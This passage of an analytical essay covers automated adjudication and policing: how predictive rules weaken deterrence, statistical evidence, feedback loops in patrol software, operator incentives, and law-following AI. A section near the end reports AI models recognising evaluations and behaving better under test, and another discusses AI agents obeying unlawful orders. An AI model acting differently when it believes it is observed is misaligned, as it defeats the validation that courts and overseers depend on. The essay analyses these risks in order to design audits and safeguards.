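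The two models share the main assumption that people weigh gains against expected punishment, so their agreement is weaker support than two independent findings would be. They differ about the best rule. Jung and colleagues count only crimes, not wrongful convictions, and under their rule courts would convict on evidence barely more probable if the defendant is guilty than if the defendant is innocent. Chen and Sigstad look for the least punishment that will deter crime, which favours severe penalties imposed only on strong evidence. Without a fairness constraint, their rule would also allow weaker evidence to convict members of groups with more to gain from crime. They treat a version that ignores fixed characteristics as the one a legal system might want.

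Later models measure incentives the same way. *Classification in Equilibrium* (2025) distinguishes a designer who wants to classify people correctly from one who wants them to comply, and finds the best rule for each. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) lets the stakes differ between groups. If people in one group lose their livelihoods when convicted and people in another pay a modest fine, equal error rates give the two groups unequal reasons to obey.

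### What happens when the program learns from the results

The analysis so far has held offence rates fixed. In practice, a developer would retrain the program on recent cases, and people would respond to its verdicts. Chen and Sigstad therefore look for an equilibrium, an offence rate that stays the same after the program is retrained and people respond to its new verdicts.

No such equilibrium is free of crime. If almost nobody in a group offended, the program would learn that members are almost always innocent, and no realistic evidence would lead it to convict them, so they could offend without risk. A group in which everyone offends is always in equilibrium, because the program convicts all its members and none of them gains by obeying.

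The example shows how a group might move from one state to the other. The program convicts on strong evidence and acquits without it only while the offence rate is between about 34% and 96%. Suppose a group starts at 50%, and 10% of its members have so much to gain from offending that an extra 57 percentage points of risk will not deter them. The verdicts deter the rest, so the offence rate falls to 10%. The retrained program then needs a likelihood ratio of 91 to convict, so it acquits everyone. Since everyone in the model has something to gain from offending, everyone offends. After the next retraining, the program convicts everyone, and the group stays in that state.

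The assumption that everybody would offend if there were no penalty is crude, and Jung and colleagues' model allows for people who never would. If 30% of the group were like that, the offence rate would swing between 10% and 70% instead of ending at 100%, which would still be a poor result for a court.

Chen and Sigstad find that a group can have up to three equilibria. One with a fairly low offence rate can be stable if the people close to indifference differ enough in what they stand to gain from offending, so that a small change in the program's strictness does not move many of them at once. The worst case occurs when the program can use people's fixed characteristics to calculate what they stand to gain. Everyone with the same characteristics then behaves alike, so the characteristics predict guilt perfectly, the evidence becomes irrelevant, and in equilibrium everybody offends. More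 data about people's circumstances can therefore lead more people to offend, even as it improves the program's predictions.

The incentive to obey is greatest when the offence rate equals k. At that point the required likelihood ratio is 1, which is the crime-minimising threshold that Jung and colleagues found. With k at 0.91, the program would give people the most reason to obey in a group where 91% were breaking the law.

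In Chen and Sigstad's model, the harm comes from using the true offence rates, which the program always has, so it doesn't depend on biased records. Patrol software that learns from arrests also has a feedback problem, but that one arises because the arrest data are misleading.

### Dividing out the group's odds, and the price

An obvious remedy is to train the program on evidence alone. This is not enough, because a program that predicts guilt from evidence still takes account of the offence rate in the whole population, and if that rate were close to zero it would convict nobody. Chen and Sigstad propose a correction that removes the offence rate too:

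(odds of guilt given everything known) ÷ (odds of guilt given fixed characteristics alone) > cut-off

Dividing the odds of guilt given the evidence by the group's starting odds recovers the likelihood ratio of the evidence. In the 1% group, strong evidence raises the odds from about 0.01 to 0.20, a ratio of 20. In the 97% group, a person without strong evidence against them has odds of about 13, but the group's starting odds were 32, so the ratio is 0.41. With a cut-off of 10, the court would convict on strong evidence in all three groups, and offending would raise everyone's risk of conviction by 57 percentage points.

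Innocent people make up the largest share of those convicted in the group that seldom offends. If all 10,000 members of the 1% group went on trial, the court would convict 60 of the 100 guilty people and 297 of the 9,900 innocent ones, so only about 17% of those convicted would be guilty. The court would have to convict them all even though it would know from its own figures that most of them were innocent.

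If the threat of punishment deterred nearly everyone, nearly everyone convicted would be innocent, yet a court that stopped convicting for that reason would remove the threat. Economists call this a commitment problem, in which a policy is worth announcing but painful to carry out. Siegel and Strulovici (2021), in *Judicial Mechanism Design*, found an extreme version. In the best system they could derive, guilty defendants accept a plea bargain and only innocent ones go to trial, but the court must still convict anyone against whom the evidence crosses a threshold. Otherwise guilty defendants would refuse the bargain and claim innocence. Siegel and Strulovici suggest that the practice of not telling jurors the sentence may reflect the value of such commitment.

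A program has no conscience that could make it depart from a fixed rule for deciding cases, but its operators can change the rule. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (2024) models an enforcer who decides whom to inspect without committing to a policy in advance, and finds that whether higher penalties reduce offending depends on how the enforcer uses its data. A court that let a developer retrain the program every year to minimise errors would have given up its commitment to a fixed rule, even if nobody had decided to.

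The figure of 17% is also a worst case, since police do not charge everyone in a neighbourhood. Suppose they charged only members of the 1% group against whom they also had independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 50. Combined with the strong evidence, this would give a ratio of 1,000, and about 91% of those convicted would be guilty. Fewer offenders would be caught, but offending would still raise a person's risk of punishment. Better evidence reduces errors and strengthens deterrence. Better knowledge of a defendant's background can reduce errors while weakening deterrence, and an overall accuracy figure does not show which of the two produced an improvement.

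### Why software cannot tell the two kinds of information apart

The correction works only if somebody has sorted the data into evidence and fixed characteristics. Suppose past burglars were more likely than other people to have large debts and to have made unexplained cash deposits. The debts came before the burglary and may have been the reason for it, while the deposits came from selling the stolen goods. Both correlate with guilt in the records. To tell them apart, one has to know whether each would have been there if the person had not committed the crime, and the records don't contain that information.

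When people try to influence an automated decision, its designer may want them to improve themselves, not just look better to the system. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) proved in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* that any procedure for designing such a system has to solve a problem of causal inference. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) notes that this requires some assumption about what causes what.

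Chen and Sigstad consider three ways of using incomplete labels from human annotators. If lawyers could label all the relevant evidence, a developer could train the program on that alone, but the lawyers would almost certainly miss some. If the developer removed the known fixed characteristics, the program could probably reconstruct them, for instance by inferring skin colour from neighbourhood. Chen and Sigstad prefer to let the program use all the information, then divide the odds it predicts by the odds that the known fixed characteristics imply.

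This last method fails if an important characteristic goes unlabelled. Suppose the court divides by the odds for a neighbourhood where 10% of people offend, without knowing that the rate is 25% among the unemployed quarter of residents and 5% among the rest. For an employed resident with strong evidence against them, the corrected figure is 9.5 instead of 20. With a cut-off of 10, the court would acquit, so the employed three quarters of the neighbourhood could offend without risk of conviction. To avoid this, Chen and Sigstad require that, among people with the same labelled characteristics, the unlabelled ones be unrelated to how much a person gains from crime. Nobody can check that directly, because the gain is not observable.

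Chen and Sigstad wrote in January 2022 that sorting the information was essentially impossible for a machine learning algorithm, though a person might do it reasonably well. That claim now needs qualifying, because a current language model could probably label a fingerprint as evidence and a date of birth as a fixed characteristic about as well as many annotators. But the model would be applying causal knowledge from the human writing it was trained on, not discovering it in the case records, and no labelling scheme would work for some facts. A night-shift worker is more likely than most people to appear on a street camera at 3 a.m., whether or not they have committed a robbery. The footage is partly evidence and partly a product of the person's job, and Chen and Sigstad leave such mixed cases for later research.

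### Character evidence and the gatecrasher

The law of evidence already keeps some predictive information away from juries. Federal Rule of Evidence 404(b), as printed in Open Casebook, forbids using a past crime to show that a person has a certain character and therefore probably acted in keeping with it this time. Lawyers usually defend the ban by saying that jurors would give the past crime too much weight. In *Character Evidence and the Object of Trial* (2001), the legal scholar Chris Sanchirico offered a defence that works even if jurors would weigh it correctly. When someone is deciding whether to break the law, nothing they do can change their existing record. The more a verdict depends on that record, the less it depends on what they decide now, and the less reason they have to obey the law.

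In Chen and Sigstad's terms, a criminal record is a fixed characteristic with respect to the next crime. The rule against character evidence then roughly corrects for the group's prior odds by leaving information out instead of dividing by those odds. The correction is incomplete because the rule lets prosecutors introduce past acts for other purposes, such as proving motive or identity. *Trial by Character* (Bavli, 2026) estimates that as many as 40–48% of admissions under Rule 404(b) misapply the rule.

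Sanchirico's reasoning also helps with a puzzle about statistical evidence. In a standard example, 1,000 people attend an event at a stadium, but only ten bought tickets. The organisers sue John, who was there, and their only evidence is that 99% of those present were gatecrashers. Most lawyers think John should win, even though they would rely on a video that was no more likely to be right. The example resembles the one about the prisoners in the yard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* treats such cases as a key challenge for the view that probability theory can describe legal proof.

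*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) starts from the same objection as in the prisoners' case, that the statistic is insensitive to the truth about the defendant. The statistic would have been practically the same if John had bought a ticket, whereas the video would probably not have shown him climbing the fence. The point also applies outside courts. Someone who holds a ticket in a million-ticket lottery does not know that it has lost until the result is published, however long the odds, but someone who has read the winning numbers in a newspaper does know, even though newspapers make mistakes.

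Enoch and colleagues propose this explanation but deny that it justifies the law. They ask readers to choose between two criminal justice systems for their own children. One convicts only on evidence that amounts to knowledge. The other doesn't require knowledge but convicts fewer innocent people. They think preferring the first would be a kind of fetishism about knowledge, and the same three scholars repeat this criticism in *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*

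Enoch and colleagues justify this by extending the incentive argument from character evidence to statistical evidence. John, standing outside the stadium, can hardly change the proportion of gatecrashers. If the court will hold everyone inside liable because of that proportion, buying a ticket does not protect him. He might stay at home, but if he goes in, he has no legal incentive to buy a ticket rather than climb the fence. Enoch and colleagues point out that the arguments about incentives and sensitivity rest on the same fact. Before the event, John wants to know whether he will escape punishment if he pays. Afterwards, the court can ask whether he would have escaped it if he had paid. If he would not have, the verdict is insensitive to whether he paid, and the law gave him no incentive to pay.

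Another of their examples shows how this fits the model. A bus causes harm. In one version, a witness who is right 70% of the time says the bus belonged to the Blue Bus Company. In the other, the only evidence is that Blue Bus owns 70% of the buses in the area. If the witness is equally reliable about every company's buses, the testimony has a likelihood ratio of 70 to 30, or about 2.3. The market share has a ratio of 1, since it would be the same whichever company owned the bus. Chen and Sigstad's correction would keep the testimony and divide out the market share. This is close to what courts do. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), a Massachusetts court refused to hold a bus company liable on "mathematical chances" alone, though Enoch and Fisher describe the case law overall as seemingly inconsistent.

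### How far the argument reaches

Gatecrashing is an unusual offence because the crowd will break in whatever John does. Enoch and colleagues concede that the argument changes when someone knows that no crime will happen if they hold back. A man wondering whether to poison his aunt will not face a murder trial if he leaves her alone, so even a court that convicted every nephew in his position would give him an excellent reason not to kill her. For crimes of this sort, the 97% column of the table is much less worrying than Chen and Sigstad's model implies. The 1% column is as worrying as before, since the court would never convict a nephew from that group even if he killed her.

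The bus companies show the same asymmetry. Suppose Blue Bus caused 70 of 100 accidents that had no witnesses, and the court makes it pay for all 100. If Blue Bus trains its drivers better and causes ten fewer accidents, it pays for ten fewer, so it still has a financial reason to be careful. Its smaller rival pays for nothing and has no such reason. Hawthorne, Isaacs and Sridharan (2021), in *Statistical evidence and incentives in the law*, agree that incentives matter in civil cases, and hold that a legal system that encouraged bad behaviour could be objectionable even if it reliably penalised wrongdoers and nobody else. But whether a given use of statistics encourages bad behaviour has to be worked out case by case. The model fits best where accusations arise whether or not a particular person has done wrong, as with benefit fraud, tax evasion or underpaid wages. Governments also have the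 most to gain from automating these cases, because there are so many of them.

Criminal records also complicate the incentive argument, because a person's record was not always fixed. If courts treat a record as evidence of guilt, people without one have an extra reason to avoid getting one. Enoch and colleagues raise this point and also mention motive, which exists before the crime but which courts readily use as evidence. The incentive argument seems to count against evidence of motive as well, so it cannot fully explain the existing rules. It is most convincing for characteristics a person never chose, such as age.

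People may also respond to punishment less than economists suppose. Jung and colleagues say that their choice between fairness measures depends on whether criminal behaviour responds to policy. If it doesn't, the case for a single threshold on predicted guilt returns, because there are no incentives to damage. Few offenders will ever have seen a formula like the one above, but they would not need to. If companies in an industry always lost in the labour court, whatever their payroll showed, employers there would learn that obeying the law didn't protect them.

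Chen and Sigstad accept that nobody is likely to let predictions alone decide cases, but they show that a perfect human judge would not solve the problem if the parties settled out of court. Suppose that both sides know the predicted probability that the judge will find for the plaintiff, and that the loser of a trial would pay its costs. If they split the saving from avoiding a trial equally, the settlement is

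(fine + trial costs) × predicted probability − ½ × trial costs

With a fine of 100 and trial costs of 20, a guilty defendant would lose 120 at trial and an innocent one would lose nothing. Given the evidence in the table, breaking the law raises the expected settlement by about 45 in the 50% group but only about 5 in the 97% group. Although the judge never makes a mistake, most defendants settle before trial.

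Even someone who accepts the incentive argument may think that avoiding errors matters more. Enoch and colleagues hold that statistics should count as much as any other evidence where the gain in incentives doesn't make up for the loss of accuracy. The incentive argument has little force for bail, where the law requires the judge to predict what the defendant will do. At a criminal trial, most of us would think it deeply wrong to convict people who are probably innocent in order to set an example.

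The totals in the example complicate this objection. The correction barely raises the number of innocent people convicted, from 450 to 456, but it changes who they are. The number falls from 300 to 9 in the 97% group and rises from 0 to 297 in the 1% group. The correction adds errors mainly by letting 3,880 guilty people in the 97% group go free. These totals depend on the three groups being the same size. If the 1% group were ten times larger than the others, as it might be for most crimes, the correction would convict about 2,970 of its innocent members, and the objection would be very strong.

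As a compromise, a court could let offence rates help to acquit people but never to convict them. It would convict only if the evidence passed the cut-off and the probability of guilt was above k. In the example, this rule would convict 159 innocent people, far fewer than either of the other rules, and would restore the deterrent in the 97% group. American law already has a similar asymmetry, since a criminal defendant may offer evidence of good character, but the prosecution generally may not be the first to introduce evidence of bad character. But members of the 1% group could still offend without fear, and if that group were also the richest, other people would have good reason to resent it.

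### Looking for a test

Chen and Sigstad planned to measure how serious the problem is, using 14 million Brazilian labour lawsuits held by a legal intelligence firm and employment records for the whole formal sector. They would train separate programs to predict outcomes from all the data, from only what lawyers identify as evidence, and from everything except known fixed characteristics. For each program, they would compare the ratio of wrongful acquittals to wrongful findings of liability across companies. Under a non-discriminatory rule, this ratio should not depend on a company's size or sector. If a program simply predicts guilt, the ratio should be higher where guilt is rare. Their paper predicts the opposite, with more wrongful acquittals for companies with a high prior likelihood of guilt, but this conflicts with their formula, under which less evidence is needed to find such companies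 liable.

The paper promised results in time for a June 2022 conference in Toronto, but Chen and Sigstad's abstract for the conference still described the study as planned. In March 2026, Sigstad's homepage listed a joint project with Chen, now called "Machine Learning and Incentives", as work in progress. The closest published work, *Perceptions of Justice* by Grolleau, Mungan and Mzoughi, assesses how effective people believe punishments by AI and by human judges to be. Such beliefs matter because a threat deters only those who believe in it, but they do not show whether anyone would offend more.

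Even the Brazilian study would measure only errors, using past judgments as a proxy for who broke the law. To find out whether prediction changes how employers behave, a researcher would need courts in some districts to adopt it before others, and would have to measure underpaid wages without relying on lawsuits, for example through random payroll inspections.

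## What automated judges and police are rewarded for

Chen and Sigstad assumed a program built only to be accurate, and found that it could still damage deterrence. Real systems also learn from whatever outcomes people happened to record, belong to agencies and companies with budgets to meet, and follow the instructions of whoever controls them. Fixing one of these problems leaves the others in place. A program with flawless training data can still serve a city that depends on fines for revenue. Even if the city is honest, its program could carry out an unlawful order from the next mayor.

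### The target in the training data

To train a program to decide cases, a developer has to pick a recorded outcome for it to match or avoid. Past verdicts are the obvious choice because courts have so many of them, but a program trained to match them learns to use anything that helps predict them, including things that should not have mattered. If the verdicts came from the two American asylum judges with grant rates of 5% and 88%, the judge's name would be the most useful predictor. If the developer deleted the names, the program would learn a rough average of the two judges, and no statute prescribes that average either.

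Written opinions have a different defect. Judges often deliberately omit some of the reasoning behind their decisions, as O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*. A language model trained on opinions may therefore learn how judges justify decisions better than how they reach them.

A court could instead reward a program for decisions that survive appeal. This sounds safer, since a higher court has checked the result, but it makes the program sensitive to who can afford to appeal. Suppose that a labour court penalises its program for every reversal, that companies appeal 40% of the wrong decisions against them and workers only 5%, and that the higher court is always right. Let q be the probability that the worker has the better case. A decision for the worker leads to a reversal with probability 0.40 × (1 − q), and a decision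 for the company with probability 0.05 × q. The program minimises reversals by finding for the worker only when

q > 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05) ≈ 0.89

The civil standard of proof is 0.5. Nobody wrote a preference for employers into this program, and its reversal rate would look excellent.

### Patrols that learn from their own arrests

Arrests are an even worse target for patrol software, because the software influences them. It recommends where to send officers, the officers record the offences they find there, and those records go back into the program. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this process as an urn of coloured balls. One officer covers two areas, A and B. The urn holds a red ball for each recorded incident in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every day the officer draws a ball, puts it back, and patrols the area of that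 colour. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. The goal is for each area's share of the patrols to match its share of the crime.

Suppose that the two areas have equal crime rates, but the records stand at 60 for A and 40 for B, perhaps because police used to patrol A more. The next recorded incident will be in A with a probability of 60%, so A's expected share of the records afterwards is

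0.6 × 61/101 + 0.4 × 60/101 = 0.6

The same calculation applies after every later incident, so the expected split stays at 60/40. In any single run, A's share of patrols drifts for a while and then settles at a random value, drawn from a beta distribution that depends only on the starting records. Here A would end up with between about 50% and 69% of patrols in 95% of runs. If the records had started at six and four, the range would be roughly 30% to 86%. The program cannot detect that the areas are alike, because it gets no data from the area the officer did not visit.

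Ensign and colleagues prove that when crime rates differ, the feedback eventually sends every patrol to the area with the higher rate. Suppose a visit to A turns up a crime 10% of the time and a visit to B 11% of the time. In proportion to these rates, B should get about 52% of the patrols, but in the long run it gets all of them. At any given split, B's crime records grow by a slightly larger percentage than A's, so B's share of the patrols keeps rising.

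However, the runaway effect can be very slow. From a 60/40 start, a typical run of this example would need about 7,000 records for A's share to fall to 50%, and something like 100 trillion for it to fall to 10%. When the difference in crime is small, a real police force would therefore suffer more from its old records than from the runaway effect. A larger difference speeds up the effect, and so does a program that drops old incidents. PredPol, a commercial patrol program, uses a limited window of past data.

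Crimes reported by residents also dampen the feedback, because people can report crimes regardless of where police patrol. If reports and police discoveries counted equally in the example, and both tracked the true crime rates, B would end up with about 54% of patrols, close to the correct 52%. But residents call the police more readily in some areas than in others, and Ensign and colleagues describe their own assumption about reporting as a strong one.

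Their correction discards some of the incidents officers find. If police spend 90% of their days in A, the program keeps only 10% of the incidents they discover there, but 90% of those they discover in B. Each area's expected number of new records is then proportional to its true crime rate, because the two percentages multiply to the same number in both areas (0.9 × 0.1 and 0.1 × 0.9). The same method works for any split of police time. A police force could apply this filter to its own data without access to the vendor's code. The filter would fail, though, if officers searched people more readily in one area than in the other, because it corrects only for how often they visit.

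Ensign and colleagues tested the filter in simulations based on Oakland, California. One area had 609 recorded drug incidents and another had 7, although estimated daily drug use was only about one and a half times as high in the first. The first area's correct share of patrols between the two was 61%, but the records alone would have given it 99%. In 300 simulated runs of a year each, PredPol's allocations varied widely without the filter. With it, they fluctuated around the correct share, though they were still quite noisy.

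The Oakland data came from an earlier study, *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016), which compared police records with drug use estimated from a national health survey. Drug use appeared fairly even across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income districts had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas. Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was similar. In a second simulation, they assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the program sent them. The algorithm then predicted with steadily higher confidence that most crime was in the areas it had already picked.

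Neither study observed a police force using the program. The Markup (2021) noted that the Oakland research did not use PredPol's actual predictions, and Motherboard's *Minority Retort* reports that the company has said it leaves out arrests and drug offences. The finding about race therefore applies to programs that use such data, and may not describe what PredPol's customers saw. The feedback result is more general. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* replies to critics that the data would become unrepresentative even if they started out representative. That is correct as long as officers record more crime where they spend more time, which is very plausible for drug possession but much less so for burglary, which victims usually report.

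### Fines, contracts and closed cases

People also respond to measured targets, and economists have a standard account of when paying them for results is a mistake. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) opens with the example of teachers, who may drill pupils more for tests and do less to encourage curiosity and creative thinking if their pay depends on test scores.

The argument carries over to a court. Suppose that officials divide their attention between closing cases quickly (t₁) and deciding them carefully (t₂). They earn a fixed sum plus a bonus of a₁ per unit of speed and a₂ per unit of care, and the effort costs them C, which depends only on their total attention. They choose t₁ and t₂ to maximise

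a₁t₁ + a₂t₂ − C(t₁ + t₂)

Moving an hour from care to speed leaves the cost unchanged and raises pay by a₁ − a₂. If a₁ is larger, care gets no attention at all, so the court needs the two bonuses to be equal. But the measurements contain errors, which make pay unpredictable, and officials who dislike risk will want compensation of

½r(a₁²σ₁² + a₂²σ₂²)

where r is their aversion to risk and each σ² is the variance of the measurement error. If nobody can measure care, σ₂² is in effect infinite and a₂ has to be zero. To preserve any care, the court must then set a₁ to zero as well, even though it can count closed cases perfectly. This is an argument for paying judges a flat salary, provided that they will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus.

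Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest splitting jobs, so that one person does the measurable tasks under strong incentives and another does the rest for a fixed wage. A city might pay a contractor for keeping its speed cameras working and leave disputed tickets to a salaried official. A learning program has no equivalent of a fixed wage, because it can't learn without a target. Its developer has to find a better target, restrict what the program may do, or give the unmeasurable part of the work to someone else.

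The agency or company that runs the program, on the other hand, could work for a flat fee. To see what happens if it keeps the fines instead, suppose that a ticketing system earns its operator 100 per ticket. Guilty recipients pay. Of the innocent ones, 10% contest the ticket and win, and the other 90% pay because a dispute would take too much of their time. If p is the probability that a recipient is guilty, the average income from a ticket is

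100 × [p + 0.9 × (1 − p)]

This comes to 90 even if the recipient is certainly innocent, so the operator earns most by ticketing everyone. Breaking the law would then raise a person's expected fine by only 10, which leaves little deterrent.

The city could charge the operator a penalty, L, for each overturned ticket. The operator would then profit from a ticket only if the income above exceeded 0.1 × (1 − p) × L. With any penalty below 900, the operator would still profit from ticketing people it knew were innocent. The table shows how large the penalty must be for the operator to ticket only people who are sufficiently likely to be guilty.

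| Certainty the city wants | 10% of the innocent contest | 50% contest | All contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,900 | 300 | 100 |
| 91% | about 11,000 | about 2,100 | about 1,000 |
| 95% | 19,900 | 3,900 | 1,900 |

For the 91% threshold, which treats penalizing an innocent person as ten times as bad as missing an offender, the penalty has to be about 110 times the fine. Most of that multiple is due to innocent people who never contest, and if they all did, ten times the fine would be enough. A city could therefore achieve much the same result by making disputes free and quick as by imposing very large penalties, and would probably find it easier.

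The example leaves out everything that might restrain a real operator, such as conscience, newspapers and elections. How freely an operator can act also depends on the kind of evidence used. A traffic camera bases each ticket on a physical measurement, whereas Michigan's automated system for detecting unemployment fraud inferred fraud from records, and its accusations stood unless people challenged them.

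Vendors that sell software for a fixed price have no direct interest in fines, but they need contracts. *AI in Criminal Justice*, by a Stanford team (Wroblewski 2026), reports that vendors market directly to police, prosecutors and courts, most of whom lack the time and expertise to evaluate the products. These buyers can see the price, the hours saved and the number of leads generated, but not the share of leads that point to innocent people. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that vendors will put their effort into what buyers can see. The Stanford paper offers no data on how contract terms affect vendors' behaviour, so this remains a prediction.

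### Whom the system obeys

An official may also deliberately order a system to break the law. Human subordinates sometimes refuse such orders. According to *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), American soldiers have a duty to disobey some unlawful orders, and civil servants have a right to refuse them, though its extent is unclear. An aspiring dictator needs human police, soldiers and bureaucrats to cooperate. O'Keefe and colleagues fear that "AI henchmen", their term for AI agents loyal only to their superiors, would remove that need.

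The number of officers needed to carry out an order matters as well as their character. If an unlawful round-up requires 20 officers, each with an independent 5% chance of refusing, there is a 64% chance that at least one refuses. If a single program with the same 5% chance of refusing replaces all 20, the chance of any refusal falls to 5%. The practical difference is smaller, because real officers influence one another and one refusal may not stop the operation. On the other hand, a program that reliably refused unlawful orders would do so everywhere at once, which no police force can guarantee.

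Punishment after the event also works less well on AI agents. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prisoner who will lose some eyesight without daily medicine. The warden takes offence at a remark and forges a doctor's note to stop the treatment. If the warden is human, the prisoner can sue him, and the state will probably pay the damages. If the warden is an AI agent, the prisoner may have nobody to sue, because the agent is not a legal person, the medical staff were deceived, and the state is immune.

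O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law should impose duties directly on AI agents, and that developers should build agents to refuse illegal instructions. Agents that can't be shown to follow the law would be ineligible for certain government roles, much as a criminal record disqualifies people from some jobs. The proposal extends to AI the ordinary legal principle that a human agent has to obey only lawful instructions.

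One difficulty is that the law currently gives AI agents no duties. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe, 2025) compares telling them to obey the law to telling cows to obey it. The proposed solution is to give AI agents legal duties without the rights of persons. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) identifies this idea as the proposal's central innovation.

Obeying the law is harder to define in a disputed case. Participants in the 2025 workshop asked whether an agent should follow a statute's text or its purpose. An agent might predict what a court would decide, but that raises the same problems as learning from past verdicts. The participants also worried that an agent might learn to refuse men's requests more often than women's, because men commit more violent crime.

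Some laws are unjust. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) treats legal compliance as necessary but not sufficient for safe AI, and leaves open whether AI systems should carry out oppressive laws. If a legislature legalised the round-up, law-following agents would carry it out, whereas a few human officers might still let people escape.

Even good laws may work badly if nobody can break them. Legislators often set penalties on the assumption that most offenders will escape. If police catch one speeding driver in 50, a fine of 100 costs drivers an average of 2 per offence. Detecting every offence automatically would raise that average to 100 without a vote by legislators. *The Right to Break the Law?* (2023) adds that legal systems need some disobedience to develop, because people who break a rule give others a chance to reconsider it. Von Ungern-Sternberg (2025), in *Automated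 law enforcement*, gives the example of a car that runs only if the driver is fit and sober. Such a car would save lives, but its owner could never break the rule and then challenge it in court.

O'Keefe and colleagues accept that perfect enforcement is undesirable and that even law-following agents may occasionally break the law. The objections are strong against an agent that enforces every parking rule but weak against one that refuses to forge medical notes or detain people without authority. The original proposal concentrates on important laws in high-stakes settings, where it seems sound. Its practical weakness is that anyone who can retrain an agent or rewrite its instructions may be able to remove the refusals. A minister who wants to influence 200 judges has to approach each one and hope that none of them talks, but if the same program is used in 200 courts, the minister may need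 to persuade only the person who maintains it.

### Systems that recognise a test

O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, want proof that AI agents will obey the law before governments entrust them with power. A test can provide that proof only if the agent behaves the same way in use. Unlike a breath tester, which cannot distinguish a laboratory sample from a driver's breath, a language model may detect that a case looks invented and behave differently.

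Developers report this in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. The AI company Anthropic wrote in 2025 that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised many tests and "would generally behave unusually well after making this observation", as quoted in Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being evaluated significantly more than earlier models had. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has a section on "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or rewarded.

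Fewer such signs would be inconclusive. The testing organisation Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being under evaluation in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Forkast reported Apollo's warning that the newer model might be less aware of tests or might only show its awareness less. Six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI added a note that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

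The effect on a measured error rate could be large. To use invented figures, suppose that a model judge errs in 1% of the cases it takes to be tests and 10% of the cases it takes to be real. If it recognises 80% of the test cases, a validation study will find an error rate of 2.8% (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10%), while real defendants face 10%. The findings about Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol come from tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), not of how it decides legal cases. But validation cases for a court would be easy to spot if they had tidy facts and fictional names. A score like the PSA does not have this problem, because it adds up nine factors in the same way whether or not it is being tested.

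### What each remedy can reach

An independent audit is most useful for exposing a bad training target. Auditors can compare arrests with a victim survey, or check whether a labour court's program requires more proof from workers than from companies. Their findings do not change what an agency earns unless somebody acts on them. The Stanford team proposes a permanent body to evaluate tools for agencies that cannot do so themselves, and notes that it could have influence without binding powers, for example through purchasing standards. Auditors can also test obedience by giving a system unlawful orders, but a system that recognises the test may refuse such orders only during tests.

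Liability gives agencies and vendors a reason to choose better targets by changing what they are rewarded for. The ticketing example suggests how large the damages would have to be when few victims sue. Insurance may weaken the effect. In cybersecurity, a comparable field, insurers seem not to have improved security practices much, according to the workshop's report. Immunity rules protect governments further. Few participants disputed that liability would deter government AI agents less than it deters human officials, so it is a particularly weak check on unlawful orders.

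Separating revenue from enforcement changes only the rewards. It would remove the reason to ticket everyone, but only if both the city and the contractor gave up the fines. An operator paid a flat fee and penalized for overturned tickets would instead do best by issuing no tickets. Patrol software would still learn from arrests no matter who received the fines, and an unlawful order would be as easy to give as before.

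A court could go further with random human retrial, in which the program decides first and a judge then decides a random share of its cases afresh, without seeing the program's answer. If the labour court scored its program only on these retrials, mistakes against workers and companies would count equally and the threshold would return to 0.5. In the ticketing example, retrying 10% of all tickets would cut the necessary penalty from about 11,000 to about 5,700, assuming that the judges recognised every innocent person. Because the cases are selected after the program has decided, it cannot behave differently in those that will be checked. Police could similarly send some patrols to randomly chosen areas, which would give them records free of feedback.

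Retrial results would be a better target than appeals, but an imperfect one, because retrials are expensive and human judges make mistakes and disagree with one another. Retrials could also reveal that somebody had ordered a program to decide unlawfully, if the judges were independent of that person. But by then the prisoner in O'Keefe and colleagues' example would already have lost some eyesight. To stop an unlawful order before it takes effect, either the system must refuse it or a human must be able to refuse it.

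## Controlled experiments with language models as judges

A random retrial shows how often a program and a judge disagree about the same case. Researchers can make a similar comparison before any court adopts a program by giving a language model a case that human judges have already decided in an experiment. Court records contain only one version of each dispute, but researchers can write several versions of an experimental case that differ in a single fact and see whether that fact changes the verdict.

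### A war-crimes appeal

In *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, Spamann and Kloehn (2016) had US federal judges spend 55 minutes on an appeal from an international war-crimes tribunal. The briefs concentrated on one easily understood issue of law. Each judge saw one of four versions of the case, in which the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic and the precedent either supported the lower court's decision or went against it. The difference between the defendants had no legal relevance.

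In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the case to GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024, and compared its decisions with those of 31 judges (32 in the original abstract). The experiment measured what influenced the decisions, so it did not need an agreed right answer. The judges responded to sympathy and much less to precedent, although law professors had predicted that precedent would influence them more than the defendant's character. GPT-4o followed precedent and showed no effect of sympathy, as did law students who had taken part in the same experiment.

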